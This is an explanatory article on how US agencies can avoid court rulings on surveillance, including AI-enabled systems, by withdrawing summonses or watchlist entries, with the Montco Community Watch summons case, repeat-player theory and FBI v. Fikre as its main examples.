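# Court oversight of AI surveillance when agencies withdraw before a ruling

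## How a surveillance lawsuit can end without a ruling

Courts can oversee government surveillance only if someone sues and the dispute lasts until a judge rules. Federal courts in the United States dismiss a case once nothing remains to decide, and an agency can often bring this about on its own by withdrawing the order, watchlist entry or program that the plaintiff challenged. Lawyers disagree about how much harm this does. The problem is older than artificial intelligence, and much of the best evidence about it concerns watchlists and demands for user data, but it now extends to the software that police and border agencies use to watch people in bulk.

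### The Montco Community Watch case

In 2025, a person identified in court papers as J. Doe ran a Facebook page and an Instagram account called Montco Community Watch in Montgomery County, Pennsylvania. Doe posted personal views on immigration and alerts about where Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers were working in public. On 11 September 2025, ICE's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), issued two summonses to Meta, which owns both platforms. DHS sought the name, postal code, email addresses and phone numbers behind the accounts, the internet address Doe had used to sign up, and a log of every visit since 1 February.

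These were administrative summonses, which an agency issues without a judge's approval. If the company refuses to comply, the agency has to ask a court to order it to. Often nobody refuses, and the person concerned may never hear of the summons unless the company tells them, as *Department of Homeland Security Withdraws Subpoena Targeting Man Who Criticized Them* explains. It was published by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), whose lawyers represented Doe. Former officials and experts estimate that DHS issues thousands of administrative subpoenas a year, possibly tens of thousands, according to press reports summarised by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026).

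Doe learned of the summonses on 3 October from an email in which Meta said it would hand over the data unless Doe produced proof of a court challenge by 13 October. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that, by the group's account, nobody in the group had known of the summonses before the email. On 16 October Doe's lawyers asked the federal district court for Northern California, where Meta has its offices, to cancel the summonses (a motion to quash). The next day the court ordered Meta not to hand over any data while it considered the motion.

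The dispute was mostly about a customs statute that DHS had cited, section 1509 of title 19 of the US Code. It lets officials summon records to check import entries, work out duties and penalties, or ensure compliance with the laws that the Customs Service administers. According to the December 2025 reply brief from Doe's lawyers, the ACLU of Pennsylvania's *Reply ISO Motion to Quash*, DHS took the last phrase to cover any law that it enforces as the successor to the Customs Service. The law it had in mind was the criminal ban on assaulting, kidnapping or threatening federal officers. The summonses gave no reason, and DHS had mentioned this law only when Meta asked. Doe's lawyers answered that Congress had defined the "records" that officials may summon as records that importers must keep and records that officials have probable cause to connect with goods that are illegal to import. A Facebook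 user's phone number is neither, and DHS's inspector general had read the statute the same way in 2017.

If the lawyers were right about section 1509, Meta could not lawfully comply, because the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 lets a company give the government a subscriber's details only with a warrant, a court order, the subscriber's consent or a subpoena that a statute authorises. DHS replied that the Act gives customers no procedure for blocking the release of this kind of record. Doe also had a constitutional argument. The ACLU of Pennsylvania's *Notice of Motion and Motion to Quash Summonses* (2025) argues that the First Amendment protects anonymous political speech and that the government therefore needs a compelling reason to identify the speaker.

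Magistrate Judge Peter Kang heard both sides on 14 January 2026. Kang gave the government a chance to withdraw the summonses, and its lawyer declined. Kang then asked for any authority, even from a court elsewhere in the country, showing that DHS administers the criminal law on threats to officers, and the lawyer had none. Two days later DHS emailed Meta to withdraw both summonses. On 28 January the two sides signed an agreement to dismiss the case, and Kang approved it the same day.

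The account of the hearing comes from Doe's lawyers, who quote the transcript in the ACLU of Pennsylvania's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Attorneys' Fees* (2026). They presume that DHS withdrew to avoid an unfavourable written order, a tactic called strategic mooting. The timing fits, but DHS gave no reason in the agreement. It may also have withdrawn because its lawyers, after their argument failed at the hearing, came to think it was a bad one.

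In the ACLU of Pennsylvania's copy of the *Stipulation of Dismissal* (2026), DHS, having withdrawn the summonses, promises not to reissue them. It also promises to send no other administrative summons or subpoena about Montco Community Watch over its social media activity from before 20 January 2026, or over "materially similar" activity afterwards. Doe's lawyers say Doe could go back to court if DHS broke the agreement, because a judge signed it. Three other Meta users, whose challenges ended in December 2025 after DHS withdrew a similar subpoena, got no such promise in the ACLU of Northern California's *Stipulation of Dismissal Pursuant to Rule 41(a)(1)(A)(ii)* (2025).

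But the promise protects only two accounts, and "materially similar" leaves room to argue about later posts. It also covers only administrative demands, so a prosecutor could still seek the same data through a grand jury, the citizens' panel that investigates crimes in secret. That gap may matter because, by November 2026, the ACLU was alleging that the government had turned to grand jury subpoenas against other critics of ICE, according to ABC News' *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics* (2026).

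Kang wrote no opinion on whether section 1509 reaches social media users, on the privacy statute or on the First Amendment, so all the disputed questions remained undecided. Another official could send the same kind of summons without defying any ruling in this case, and the next person to get Meta's email would have to make the same arguments from the beginning. Doe's lawyers counted 162 hours spent on those arguments and asked the court to order the government to pay $92,984.18 in fees and costs.

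### Why a federal court needs a live dispute

In judicial review, a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. Doe sought it through a motion to quash. Other people seek it by suing an agency or by objecting at their own criminal trial to how the police obtained evidence.

Federal judges may carry out this examination only while deciding an actual dispute, because Article III of the Constitution limits their power to "Cases" and "Controversies". In 1793 the justices of the Supreme Court declined to answer a list of legal questions from President Washington's administration, and federal courts have refused to give advisory opinions ever since. Defenders of the rule usually say that unelected judges should not review policy at large, and that people with something at stake make better arguments. British judges have more freedom, since the House of Lords held in 1999 that it could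 hear a public-law appeal that no longer mattered to the parties if there was a good public-interest reason to do so.

A person who sues must have standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. In surveillance cases, the injury is usually the hardest of these to show, because people rarely know that an agency is watching them. Doe had evidence to show a judge because Meta sent an email.

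A plaintiff must have standing when a case begins, and the dispute must stay alive until the case ends. Once a decision could no longer affect the parties, a federal court must dismiss the case as moot, even after years of argument or in the middle of an appeal. A limited remedy can be enough to keep a case alive. In 1992 the Supreme Court let the Church of Scientology keep contesting a tax summons although the tax authorities already had the tapes they wanted, because a judge could still order the tapes returned or destroyed. Similarly, if Meta had handed over Doe's data, a court might still have been able to order a remedy. But when an agency withdraws a summons that nobody has obeyed, there is no data to return and no summons left to cancel. In a related case about a subpoena to Google, ACLU lawyers conceded in the ACLU's *Notice of Voluntary Dismissal Pursuant to Rule 41(a)(1)(A)(i)*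 (2026) that a withdrawn subpoena "cannot be quashed".

Under the voluntary cessation rule, an exception to mootness, a defendant who stops only after being sued must show that the conduct cannot reasonably be expected to recur. Doe never tested this rule in the Montco case, which ended because Doe agreed to drop it in return for the signed promise, not because a judge held it moot. That choice is understandable for someone who wants to stay anonymous, since a court might have ruled against Doe.

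The public lost less than it might seem, at least directly, when Kang wrote nothing. A district court's ruling binds the parties, and other judges may find it persuasive but need not follow it. Binding precedent, which lower courts must follow in later cases, comes from the federal appeals courts, each for its own circuit, and from the Supreme Court for the whole country. Kang therefore could not have made a rule for the next user. The public did lose a written opinion that other lawyers could have quoted and the chance of an appeal, which could have produced such a rule.

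Whether a withdrawal ends a case also depends on what the plaintiff asked for. An injunction orders someone to do something or to stop doing it, and a court can punish anyone who disobeys. A declaration formally states the parties' legal rights without ordering anything. Both concern the future, so neither serves a purpose once the agency has stopped for good. Damages are money for harm already done, so a claim for them can continue after a withdrawal. But the federal government is immune from damages claims unless Congress has consented to them, and individual officers have immunities of their own. Doe asked only for the cancellation of the summonses, so the court had nothing left to grant after DHS cancelled them itself.

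### Ways to end a case early

The simplest way for an agency to end a case is to withdraw its summons. Other ways differ in what the agency must give up, and some require the other side's agreement.

- Withdraw the order. The Justice Department did this in July 2026 with its subpoenas for New York Times reporters' phone records and grand jury testimony, as described in CBS News' *DOJ to withdraw subpoenas for New York Times reporters in leak investigation* (2026). A judge had by then noticed that the department had skipped its rules for subpoenaing reporters, according to Techdirt's *DOJ Withdraws NY Times Subpoenas* (2026).
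- Change the policy. This can happen very late. In an immigration case about temporary protected status, a form of permission to stay in the country, a panel of three appeals judges ruled for the government by two votes to one, and a larger panel of the same court then set that ruling aside in order to rehear the case. Before it could, the government reversed its decisions to end the protection. The rehearing never took place, and a district judge later dismissed the case, largely as moot, according to the Northern District of California's *Ramos v. Nielsen* (2025). Neither side was left with an appeals ruling.
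- Remove the plaintiff from a list, or restore a record. The government can take a traveller off the No Fly List while the traveller's lawsuit is still running. In the District of Alaska's *Kashikov v. Noem* (2025), DHS agreed to reactivate a foreign student's record, backdated so as to leave no gap, and not to end it again on the strength of a criminal records search alone.
- Drop a prosecution. In *United States v. Michaud* (2017), federal prosecutors gave up a child pornography case rather than show the defence the code with which the FBI had hacked the defendant's computer.
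- Drop an appeal. An agency that loses before a district judge can accept the loss in that one case and so keep the question away from the appeals court, whose answer would bind it everywhere in the circuit. A government is what lawyers call a repeat player. It litigates the same issue many times and can afford to choose the case in which it wants the answer.
- Settle. Five journalists who sued over questioning at the US border got new guidance for certain border units, and money for their legal costs, in the agreement that the ACLU's *Landmark Settlement Announced in Lawsuit Challenging Unlawful Questioning of Journalists* describes.

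### From a summons to a surveillance system

Nothing in the Montco papers concerns AI, and a clerk could have looked up what DHS wanted in a few minutes. AI-enabled surveillance uses software to match, score, recognise or search people's data at a scale that human staff could not manage. London's Metropolitan Police point cameras at crowds and compare each passing face with a watchlist. American police forces and federal agencies use Clearview AI, which searches billions of photographs from the web for a given face. The US Transportation Security Administration runs Secure Flight, which compares airline passengers' names and birth dates with government watchlists. Border officers use the Automated Targeting System to select travellers and cargo for closer inspection. Secure Flight is fairly plain record matching, and some engineers would not call it AI, but it belongs here because of its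 scale and because a wrong match can keep a person off a plane.

Lawsuits over summonses may not show how lawsuits over AI surveillance systems will end. DHS can withdraw a summons with one email and lose nothing else. A police force that uses face recognition in its daily work would lose a great deal by switching it off, so that kind of withdrawal should be rarer. But the force may be able to end one person's lawsuit by deleting that person from the watchlist, without switching anything off. Lawsuits over large-scale data matching do sometimes reach a ruling. Law360's *DOJ Policy Checking Voters' Immigration Status Banned* reports that a federal judge in Washington, D.C., struck down a Justice Department policy of collecting unredacted state voter records to check against immigration databases.

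Some critics think that ending cases in these ways defeats judicial review of AI-enabled state surveillance, because agencies can back out of the cases they expect to lose and continue the same practice against everyone else. Others think judges can already prevent this, mainly by refusing to treat a case as over just because the defendant has stopped for now. A third group counts a withdrawal as a success, since the person who sued got what they asked for. Doe's lawyer Stephen Loney writes that his side "undisputedly won", though he also accuses DHS of an abusive pattern of issuing subpoenas and then backing down. Still others would base oversight on legislatures, inspectors and advance approval instead of lawsuits, so that people's protection doesn't depend on getting an email from Meta and having lawyers who can spend 162 hours on the case.

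## The view that agencies escape review by withdrawing

Doe mainly needed to stay anonymous, and the withdrawal secured that, while DHS had thousands of other administrative subpoenas to consider. People who believe withdrawing defeats judicial review start from this difference. The person who sues usually cares about one demand, while the agency also cares about the rule that will govern all its others.

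### Repeat players choose which cases make the law

The American legal scholar Marc Galanter gave the argument its classic form in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974). He contrasted repeat players with "one-shotters", who rarely go to court. A divorcing spouse or someone hurt in a car crash is a one-shotter. An insurer or a tax authority is a repeat player, with little at stake in any single case and enough money to plan for the long run.

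A court case can produce a result for the parties and a rule for later cases. One-shotters care almost entirely about the result. Repeat players may accept a worse result to avoid an unfavourable rule, so Galanter expected them to settle cases likely to produce unfavourable rules and fight those likely to produce favourable ones. One-shotters are usually glad to settle. Over time, the published rulings come to favour repeat players, even if every judge is fair.

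One of Galanter's illustrations came from Stewart Macaulay's 1966 study of car manufacturers and the dealers who sued them for cancelling their franchises. A manufacturer could sensibly spend $40,000 in lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, because the ruling would guide it in later cases. It could also settle with any dealer whose facts were strong and go to court against the rest. The dealers cared more about money than precedent, so they had little reason to refuse a settlement.

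Most of the critics' case is Galanter's argument with DHS in place of the manufacturer and Meta's users in place of the dealers. But Galanter presented the essay as speculation and pointed out some limits. Most lawsuits involve no disagreement about what the rule is. An organisation also acts through employees, whose interests may differ from its own. A prosecutor may take a weak but well-publicised case to trial so that any decision to let the defendant go falls to a judge or jury. Officials at a surveillance agency could feel similar pressure to fight a case the agency would do better to drop.

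*Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts* (2024) reports that later studies have generally found that governments win more often than businesses, and businesses more often than individuals. That fits Galanter's account, but governments might also win more because they have better lawyers or the law favors them.

To separate these explanations, Cohen and Spitzer (2000), in *The Government Litigant Advantage*, looked at which cases the US government takes to the Supreme Court. A defeat there changes what the government must do nationwide, while a defeat in a lower court may require it only to treat one plaintiff differently. A private company that loses usually risks less by appealing, because a nationwide ruling would mostly affect others.

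In 1997, for example, the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, lost a case about whether it had to open its meetings to the public. The Justice Department declined its request to support an appeal. A source at the department told *Science* magazine that if the appeal failed, "the ramifications weren't limited to the academy".

Cohen and Spitzer found that in Supreme Court decisions from the 1985 to 1997 terms, the government won 71% of the cases it had brought to the Court and 60% of those its opponents had brought. That gap alone proves little, because the Court tends to reverse the rulings it agrees to review. They therefore estimated how often the government would win if only this tendency and the Court's general sympathy for the government affected the results. In 90 cases, the petition to the Supreme Court was the government's first chance to drop the matter. The government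 won 71 of these, or 79%, compared with an expected 65%. Seventy-one wins would be 65% of 109 cases, so they infer that the government had held back about 19 cases that the Court would have heard and decided against it.

Nobody has observed those 19 cases, and the estimate behind them only just passes the usual test of statistical significance. An earlier study by Kevin McGuire attributed the government's success to its lawyers' experience and found no separate effect of choosing cases well. Cohen and Spitzer dispute McGuire's method. Their study covers appeals the government never filed, not demands it withdrew in the middle of a lawsuit, and they take no position on whether the advantage is good or bad. Still, their study is evidence that the federal government considers how a case affects its wider interests before letting the highest court rule.

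### Why governments have more reason to moot a case

Davis and Reaves (2019) applied this reasoning to withdrawals in *The Point Isn't Moot*, an essay for the *Yale Law Journal Forum*. Both were lawyers at the Becket Fund for Religious Liberty, a non-profit firm that brings religious freedom cases. They argued that governments are more likely than private defendants to moot cases strategically, because governments have stronger incentives to do so and find it easier.

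Government agencies have an incentive to withdraw because they are in court repeatedly and can drop a bad case and wait for a better one, while a small business that drops its case may never get another. Withdrawing is also easier for agencies because plaintiffs often cannot sue them for damages.

A government can also reverse a change more easily than a private company can. A company can sign an irrevocable promise, as Nike did in a trademark case that the Supreme Court held moot in 2013. A legislature cannot stop a later legislature from passing the old law again, and agencies are expected to keep rethinking their policies. Elections also bring in officials who may favour the abandoned policy more than their predecessors did. Davis and Reaves describe a case in which the ACLU of Massachusetts sued over a federal grant to the US Conference of Catholic Bishops for helping victims of human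 trafficking, because the bishops would not let the money pay for abortions or contraception. A new administration let the grants expire, and an appeals court held the case moot. The next administration resumed the same type of grant to the same organisation, and another lawsuit followed. The dispute took nearly a decade, and it could have happened without anyone acting in bad faith.

They also argue that the public loses more in these cases, because suits against governments often raise constitutional questions that affect many people. Officials are usually immune from damages unless earlier rulings have clearly established the right they violated. If governments can moot the cases they would lose, courts may never issue those rulings.

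Davis and Reaves's main example is a New York City rule that barred people with a licence to keep a handgun at home from taking it anywhere except seven shooting ranges in the city. Three gun owners and a gun rights association sued in 2013. The city defended the rule as necessary for public safety and won in two courts. In January 2019 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case. The city then changed the rule to allow trips to second homes and to ranges elsewhere, as the plaintiffs had asked, and the state passed a law that made the old rule illegal. Davis and Reaves write that the city admitted it had acted because it expected to lose, and that it kept arguing the old rule had been constitutional.

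The tactic worked in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. City of New York* (2020), where the Supreme Court held in an unsigned opinion that the challenge to the old rule was moot and left the lower courts to consider whether the plaintiffs could still add a claim for damages. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in dissent that the majority had let the city manipulate the Court's docket.

The Florida prison system tried something similar on a smaller scale and failed. For about ten years it refused kosher food to Orthodox Jewish prisoners and won in court against several who sued without a lawyer. Then a prisoner with an experienced lawyer brought the same kind of claim. The prison system began serving kosher meals in that prisoner's unit only, and argued that the case was moot. The federal appeals court for the region disagreed and ruled against the state in 2013. This case fits Galanter's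 theory better than the gun case does, because the policy stayed the same for years and the state changed tactics when it faced a stronger opponent.

Other prisons have made the same kind of exception. Massachusetts gave kosher meals to one prisoner who had sued, and the case ended as moot with the prisoner's agreement. The federal Bureau of Prisons offered a deaf prisoner a sign-language interpreter. A district judge dismissed that claim as moot, but an appeals court revived it. Moser (2025) argues in *Bringing Cases Back to Life* that an exception for one prisoner should never be enough to end a case. The *Michigan Law Review* article *Mooting Unilateral Mootness* uses the term "unilateral mootness" for the general tactic, in which a defendant ends a case against the plaintiff's wishes by giving the plaintiff everything they asked for. An agency that took one traveller off a watchlist after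 a lawsuit would be doing much the same thing.

### A worked example with 1,000 demands

An example with invented numbers shows how strong the incentive to withdraw can be. Suppose an agency sends companies 1,000 demands for user data. The companies tell 200 of the people concerned, and 10 of them sue. If the agency withdraws those 10 demands, it still gets the data from the other 990, and no court has ruled on whether any of the 1,000 was lawful.

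Now take one of the ten lawsuits. Let p be the chance that the agency would lose if it let the court rule. Suppose that losing would end the whole practice, which is worth L to the agency. Winning would let it keep the single demand, worth W, and would also give it a favourable precedent, worth G. If the agency withdraws, it gives up the single demand but keeps the practice. Compared with that, fighting carries a chance p of losing L and a chance 1 − p of gaining W + G. So the agency does better to withdraw when

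pL > (1 − p)(W + G)

Measured in demands, W is 1 and L is 990. If the chance of losing is 30%, the left side is 297 and the right side is 0.7 × (1 + G). The agency should therefore withdraw unless the precedent is worth more than about 423 demands, even though it has a 70% chance of winning.

It is hard to see how a favorable precedent could be worth 423 demands to an agency that already gets 99% of the data it asks for. The agency loses only ten demands in every thousand to lawsuits, so a ruling that ended the lawsuits would have to apply to more than forty further batches of 1,000 to be worth that much. But a defeat would also apply to those batches, so L would grow much faster than G. G could be large for other reasons, such as if companies had begun to refuse the demands, or if the agency wanted a court's approval before expanding the practice.

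Whether the agency should fight or withdraw depends heavily on its chance of losing. At a 5% chance, it should fight if a favorable precedent is worth more than about 51 demands. At 1%, the threshold falls to about 9. An agency with solid legal authority therefore has good reason to let the court rule, and the critics' worry applies mainly to practices whose legality is in real doubt.

Telling more people changes the result only modestly. Suppose the companies told all 1,000 people and one in twenty still sued. The agency would face 50 lawsuits, and it could withdraw those 50 demands and keep the other 950. If winning one case would rescue all 50 demands, so that W is 50, the agency should still withdraw unless the precedent is worth more than about 357 demands. With ten lawsuits, counted in the same way, that threshold is 414.

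If the precedent is worth nothing, the formula implies that the agency should withdraw as long as the share of people who sue is smaller than its chance of losing. If that chance is 30%, it would take more than 300 lawsuits to make the agency fight. Notifying people therefore does little unless they can also find lawyers.

This argument depends heavily on the assumption that a defeat ends the whole practice. If an agency could lose in a district court and carry on against everyone else, L would be close to zero, and the agency should fight there and not appeal if it loses. Cohen and Spitzer describe the Department of Health and Human Services doing this in the early 1980s, when it lost a series of cases over welfare and disability benefits, did not appeal, and kept its policies.

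DHS nevertheless withdrew the Montco summonses in a district court. If it wanted to avoid a ruling, it may have done so because it depends on companies to hand over the data. A written opinion that section 1509 does not reach social media users would have given Meta's lawyers a good reason to refuse the next summons.

The model also holds the number of lawsuits fixed, so it probably overstates the benefit of withdrawing. Galanter counted a reputation for fighting as an asset for a repeat player. If an agency always backs down, people will learn that suing works, more of them will sue, and the agency will eventually have to defend a case. That may not happen for a long time, because each challenge takes lawyers so many hours.

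### How far the examples support the view

Davis and Reaves were advocates who chose their examples to make a case. Much of their essay comes from a brief that their firm filed in the gun case, where Becket (2019) said its "experience" showed that governments frequently change policy to moot good religious freedom claims. The firm has direct knowledge of such cases, but it sees an unusual set of them, in which someone has already objected strongly enough to a government's actions to hire specialist lawyers. Davis and Reaves conclude that governments use the tactic "with some frequency" without counting how often governments change a policy during a lawsuit for ordinary reasons. They accept that many of these changes may be sincere.

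Several of their examples are also failed attempts. Besides the Florida and Bureau of Prisons cases, they cite the Florida Bar, which broke its own binding procedures to moot a challenge to its rules on lawyers' advertising, and a Utah county that announced it was changing a law to get the best outcome in a lawsuit over roads. Appeals courts ruled that neither case was moot. So judges can recognize the tactic, at least when the defendant uses it clumsily. But failures are the easiest cases to find, because a judge has written an opinion about them. When a withdrawal succeeds early, often the only record is a docket entry closing the case. The published examples therefore can't show how often the tactic works.

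Even the success in New York was partial. The Supreme Court cancelled the appeals court ruling that had upheld the old rule, so the city lost a favourable precedent, and the new state law kept it from bringing the rule back. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed that the case was moot but urged the Court to take up the underlying question soon, perhaps in one of the pending gun cases. Two years later the same association persuaded the Court to strike down New York State's requirement that people show a special need to carry a handgun in public. The city had gained some time against an association that litigates repeatedly. An anonymous Facebook user with a ten-day deadline is in a much weaker position, unless an organisation such as the ACLU keeps finding new plaintiffs.

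The problem is also worse for surveillance than in the gun case because the city and the state had to change their rules in public, through people whom voters could remove. *Manufacturing Sovereign State Mootness*, a 2021 article in the *William & Mary Law Review*, argues that courts should give weight to a change made by elected lawmakers but should treat a reversal by unelected officials like one by a private defendant. When an agency withdraws a surveillance demand, unelected officials nearly always make the decision.

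Motive is the hardest part of the view to prove. New York City was unusually open about its reasons, but DHS gave none in the Montco agreement, and an agency's lawyers normally keep their advice confidential. Some lower courts have made proof harder by presuming that governments act in good faith when they stop what a plaintiff has challenged. In *Brief of Patrick G. Eddington as Amicus Curiae in Support of Respondent*, Eddington (2023) objects that this makes the plaintiff prove that the withdrawal was strategic, when ordinarily the defendant has to prove that the case is over. Eddington is a former CIA analyst who studies government surveillance at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He wrote in support of the traveller in *FBI v. Fikre*, a Supreme Court case about the No Fly List. In a separate brief for the same side, the Cato Institute accepts that government lawyers may properly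 try to moot a case that could set a bad precedent, but it thinks the practice is strategic and that this is reason enough for courts to be sceptical.

A withdrawal can be both strategic and sincere. An agency's lawyers may expect to lose because they have come to think the practice is illegal, and then dropping the case is partly obedience to the law. How the agency treats everyone else is better evidence of evasion than its motive is. If DHS had stopped using section 1509 against social media users after the Montco hearing, its reasons for withdrawing would hardly matter. The Florida prison system, by contrast, changed the food in one unit and kept its policy everywhere else.

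## The view that courts can keep a withdrawn case alive

Under the voluntary cessation rule, a judge can keep a case going without knowing why the agency withdrew. The judge considers what the agency is likely to do next, and the agency has to supply the proof. People who think courts can already deal with strategic mooting rely mostly on this rule. They argue that an agency that takes one traveller off a watchlist, but leaves the list and its criteria unchanged, should have to keep defending the case. The Supreme Court's unanimous ruling in *Federal Bureau of Investigation et al. v. Fikre* (2024) supports them. A year later, though, an appeals court dismissed the case of another traveller who had received the same written assurance as Fikre.

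### Four cases behind the rule

In *United States v. W.T. Grant Co.* (1953), the government sued John Hancock, a company director, and six companies under a law that bars one person from sitting on the boards of competing companies. Hancock soon resigned the disputed seats, and the companies told the court that the practice had stopped and that they had no plans to revive it. The Supreme Court held that this did not make the case moot, because a defendant who could end a lawsuit by stopping would be free to start again after the dismissal. The companies could still have had the case dismissed by showing that the practice could not reasonably be expected to resume, but the Court described that burden as heavy.

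The government still lost, because a plaintiff seeking an injunction has to show a real danger that the defendant will do it again, which is more than it takes to keep the case open. The trial judge had seen little danger of that from a director who had already resigned, and the Supreme Court let that judgment stand. A plaintiff can therefore defeat a mootness argument and still not get an injunction.

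Governments faced the same test in *City of Mesquite v. Aladdin's Castle* (1982). An arcade company challenged a Texas city's licensing ordinance, including a phrase about applicants' connections with "criminal elements". The city deleted the phrase while the case was on appeal, but the Supreme Court still ruled on it because the city could restore the phrase once the lower court's judgment was gone. The city had already reversed itself once in the same dispute, lowering an age limit for Aladdin's customers from 17 to 7 and then cancelling the exemption in response to a state court's judgment. In *Far from a “Moot” Issue*, a law student's article on how courts treat governments that stop the conduct being challenged, Janssen (2021) reads the opinion as requiring certainty that the old conduct cannot return. The Court ultimately found the phrase clear enough to be constitutional.

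The strictest wording comes from *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw Environmental Services* (2000). Environmental groups had sued a company in South Carolina for repeatedly discharging more mercury into a river than its permit allowed. The company later began to comply, then closed the plant but kept the permit. The Court held that a defendant must make it "absolutely clear" that the wrong could not reasonably be expected to recur. It sent the case back so that the lower courts could decide whether closing the plant was enough. The justices were also concerned that dropping a case at a late stage would waste years of work by the parties and the courts.

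Nike met the test in *Already v. Nike* (2013). It had sued a small rival, Already, over a shoe design, and Already had asked the court to cancel Nike's trademark. Nike then dropped its claim and promised, unconditionally and irrevocably, never to sue Already or its customers over any existing shoe or any later one that closely resembled it. The Court put the burden on Nike and held that Nike had met it. Already could not name any shoe it planned to make that fell outside the promise. The promise's coverage of future shoes mattered because without it Already would have risked another lawsuit with each new design.

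To end the case, a defendant must also have undone the effects of what it did. An agency that closes a program but keeps some of the data may still face a ruling, as Baltimore's police did after ending their aerial surveillance program.

Many scholars think these cases are hard to square with Article III, because courts can hear only live disputes and these seem to have ended. Tyler Lindley proposes a solution in an abstract reprinted in *Important New Articles on Mootness and on Judge-Made Law*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Lindley argues that voluntary cessation is not an exception to mootness, because the plaintiff's present harm becomes a possible future harm once the defendant stops. On this view, the judge should estimate the likelihood of that harm with Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability in light of evidence.

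For example, the No Fly List held about 1,000 US citizens and permanent residents in 2016, or roughly one in 300,000. An American picked at random could not sue over so small a risk. But someone the government has listed before has some feature, such as their travel history or the mosque they attend, that once led officials to act. If that feature raised their chance of being listed again to 1%, a figure chosen for illustration, their risk would be 3,000 times the ordinary one. Nobody outside the government can work out the real figure, so the burden of proof matters. A new plaintiff has to prove the risk, while a plaintiff whose case is already under way can insist that the government disprove it.

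### Conduct that ends too quickly to review

Another exception covers actions that expire on their own before a court can rule on them, which judges call "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The Supreme Court introduced the phrase in a 1911 case about an expired Interstate Commerce Commission order, and has since applied the exception to cases about elections and pregnancies. In *Moharam v. Transportation Security Administration* (2025), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, set out two conditions. The action must be too short to litigate fully before it ends, and there must be a reasonable expectation that the same person will face the same action again. Whoever invokes the exception must prove both, whereas under voluntary cessation the burden falls on the defendant.

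Surveillance cases seldom fit the exception for disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review." A watchlist entry can last for years, usually until an official decides to end it. An administrative summons looks brief, but if DHS had not withdrawn, the Montco case could have reached a ruling after Judge Kang ordered Meta not to hand over Doe's data. The requirement that the same person be likely to face the action again is a bigger obstacle, because an agency that backs down against one Facebook user will probably send its next summons about someone else.

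Plaintiffs can sometimes keep a case alive with a class action, in which one person sues on behalf of everyone in the same position. Once a judge has certified the class, its members have a legal status of their own, as Janssen explains, and the case can continue even if the agency gives the named plaintiff everything they wanted. But the agency may do this before the judge certifies the class. A class of people under surveillance is also hard to assemble when most of them don't know they belong to it.

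### The presumption of good faith

For years many lower courts applied voluntary cessation less strictly to governments. In a 2009 case about a Texas prisoner's access to chapel services, the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, gave officials a lighter burden because it saw them as public servants, not self-interested private parties. The Third Circuit in Philadelphia also presumes that officials act in good faith. The Eleventh Circuit in Atlanta presumes that a government that has stopped a practice will not resume it, although a plaintiff can rebut this. In a 2006 case about a change in the law, the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, required the plaintiff to show that the government was virtually certain to bring the old law back.

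Janssen takes much of this list from the brief that Becket, a critic of the presumption, filed in the New York gun case. But New York City relied on the same trend in its defence, telling the Supreme Court that every appeals court to consider the matter had agreed. The Court held the case moot because of the new state law, so it did not need the presumption and did not adopt it.

Judges are understandably reluctant to accuse officials of repealing a law to trick a court, and lawmakers have to act in public. Neither reason for the presumption applies well to a watchlist. An official can remove a name without explaining why, and according to the ACLU's *Brief for the American Civil Liberties Union* (2023), no published regulation governs how names are added or removed. Even a judge who accepts the presumption for formal policy changes has little reason to extend it to a decision about one traveller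 that the agency can reverse the next day.

### FBI v. Fikre

Yonas Fikre's family left Eritrea during a war when he was a child and eventually moved to the United States. He became a citizen and lived in Portland, Oregon. In late 2009 he went to Sudan, where he had relatives, to start a business selling consumer electronics. The rest of this account comes from his complaint. The government did not contest it at this stage, so the courts assumed it was true without deciding whether it was.

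The US embassy invited Fikre to what he thought was a lunch, but two FBI agents took him to a small meeting room. They told him he was on the No Fly List and could not go home. They questioned him about the mosque he attended in Portland and offered to help him get off the list if he would inform on other worshippers. He refused. Some weeks later he travelled to the United Arab Emirates, where the authorities arrested and tortured him and asked about the same mosque. They held him for 106 days, and one interrogator told him the FBI had requested it. He then went to Sweden and sued the US government from there in 2013. The Swedish government flew him back to Portland by private jet in February 2015.

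Fikre claimed that the government had given him no notice of the listing, no reasons for it and no proper way to contest it, and that it had listed him because of his race, national origin and religion. He asked for a declaration that the government had acted illegally and an injunction against keeping him on the list. In May 2016 the government told him, without explanation, that it had taken him off the list. It asked the district court to dismiss the case as moot, and the court did.

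The Ninth Circuit revived the case in 2018. According to Justia's summary of the ruling, *Fikre v. FBI* (2018), the judges thought the removal was probably discretionary and not the result of a broad change in policy. The government had neither promised to avoid listing Fikre again for the same reasons nor adopted a procedure requiring new information before it did so. The judges also found that removing him had not undone all the effects of listing him.

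Back in the district court, the government submitted a declaration by Christopher Courtright, an official at the Terrorist Screening Center, the FBI-run office that keeps the list. Courtright stated that the government would not put Fikre on the list in the future "based on the currently available information". The district court dismissed the case again, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit revived it again. Soon after, the Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas, decided that a nearly identical assurance had made another citizen's case moot. The Supreme Court took Fikre's case to settle the disagreement.

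In March 2024, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for all nine justices that the declaration might mean nothing Fikre had already done was enough to put him back on the list. But if Fikre attended the same mosque again or refused another request to become an informant, that would be new information, and Courtright had not said whether the government would list him for it. Nike had closed the same gap by promising not to sue over future shoes.

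The government also argued that Fikre had been off the list since 2016 and had presumably mixed freely with other Muslims since then without any trouble. The Supreme Court answered that a case does not become moot just because the defendant stops the conduct and then litigates for some years. It added that the government could not make up for the assurance it had not given by guessing at what Fikre had been doing, since he might have stayed away from the mosque for fear of going back on the list.

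The Court held that agencies need not admit to having broken the law, though they worry that a strict test will force them to. It also said that many cases become moot while the defendant still insists it was right. An admission matters only as evidence of what the defendant will do later. The Court called its judgment provisional, because the government had yet to test Fikre's allegations and might still produce facts that would make the case moot.

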